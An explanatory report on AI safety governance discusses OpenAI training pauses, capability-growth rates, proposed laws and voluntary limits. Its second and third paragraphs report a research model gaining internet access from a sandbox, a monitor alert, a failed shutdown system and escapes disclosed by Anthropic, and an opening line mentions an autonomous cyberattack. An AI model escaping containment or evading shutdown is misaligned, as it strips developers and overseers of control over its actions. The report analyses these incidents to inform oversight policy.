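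Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). In September he talked to staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). OpenAI was so short of compute at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. When customers are waiting for compute, a short pause leaves little hardware idle because the company can use it to serve them.

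On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that an automated monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The shutdown system then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the training run involved.

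The company changed several practices afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and frontier training without live internet access. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before they continue it. Anthropic, which had disclosed escapes of its own, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, according to 北京商报.

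The pauses gained very little time, since 11 days is a tenth of a doubling at METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. They were useful because engineers repaired specific faults while training was stopped. This is some evidence that people can learn from near misses during the slow phase, at least when the misses are visible and do limited damage. It is weaker evidence that they could do so with a model that conceals what it is doing. OpenAI also decided by itself when to stop and resume, and competition could make the next pause harder.

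### Laws and doublings

Governments move much more slowly. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That is five doublings at METR's rate, or 32-fold growth:

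| Delay | Length | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 7% |
| Time a rival needs to catch a halted leader, in Gan's scenario | 12 months | 10-fold |
| Start of most measures in the SAFE AI Act | 18 months | 32-fold |
| Plan A's agreement between the United States and China | At least 25 months | At least 120-fold |

After five doublings, public models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about five months, up from 27 hours. Being able to do tasks 32 times as long would not make the models 32 times as dangerous, and the trend could slow down. But the 18 months would begin only once Congress had passed the law, and if each doubling kept taking a fifth less time than the one before, the whole series of doublings would end before the 18 months did.

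Companies could adopt limits much sooner. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company commit to a series of common capability limits and cross each one only when its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that the measure excludes reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay below such a limit while its models kept improving at science and programming.

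Pachocki's limits would at least make permission depend on progress in safety rather than on a date. In Gan's terms, they would require a certain amount of *S* before the next increase in *F*. The commitment would still be voluntary, and in Gan's racing model, companies have a strong reason to abandon it if even one competitor does not join.

### Slow adoption and early choices

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there is far more time than these comparisons suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and methods around it. They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from getting people to adopt them. Hospitals, banks and other organisations adopt new tools only as fast as people and rules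 can change, and are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

On this view, societies can control AI as they control other technologies, by learning from early uses and correcting mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient rather than limit who may develop AI, since such limits could concentrate power in a few companies. They also doubt that greater intelligence would automatically bring greater power, because much depends on knowledge that people can gain only by acting in the world.

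The argument from slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals and power grids, but less so for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. Slow adoption protects people from dangers that spread with use, but not from those that arise during development. OpenAI's July and September incidents each involved at least one model that no customer had adopted.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, the research group that described the industrial explosion, give another reason not to rely on slow adoption. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they accept that some problems can wait until better AI can help with them, but argue that other opportunities close early. For example, rules to stop a small group from using AI to seize power have to exist before any group can do so, and agreeing on how to share resources in space is easier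 before anyone can claim them.

An agreement to monitor compute may be another such opportunity. In Gan's main example, two countries can support a pause if they begin while the follower needs a year to catch up, but not if it needs only six months. Inspectors can also look for large data centres now, but better algorithms may later let a project do the same work in a small one.
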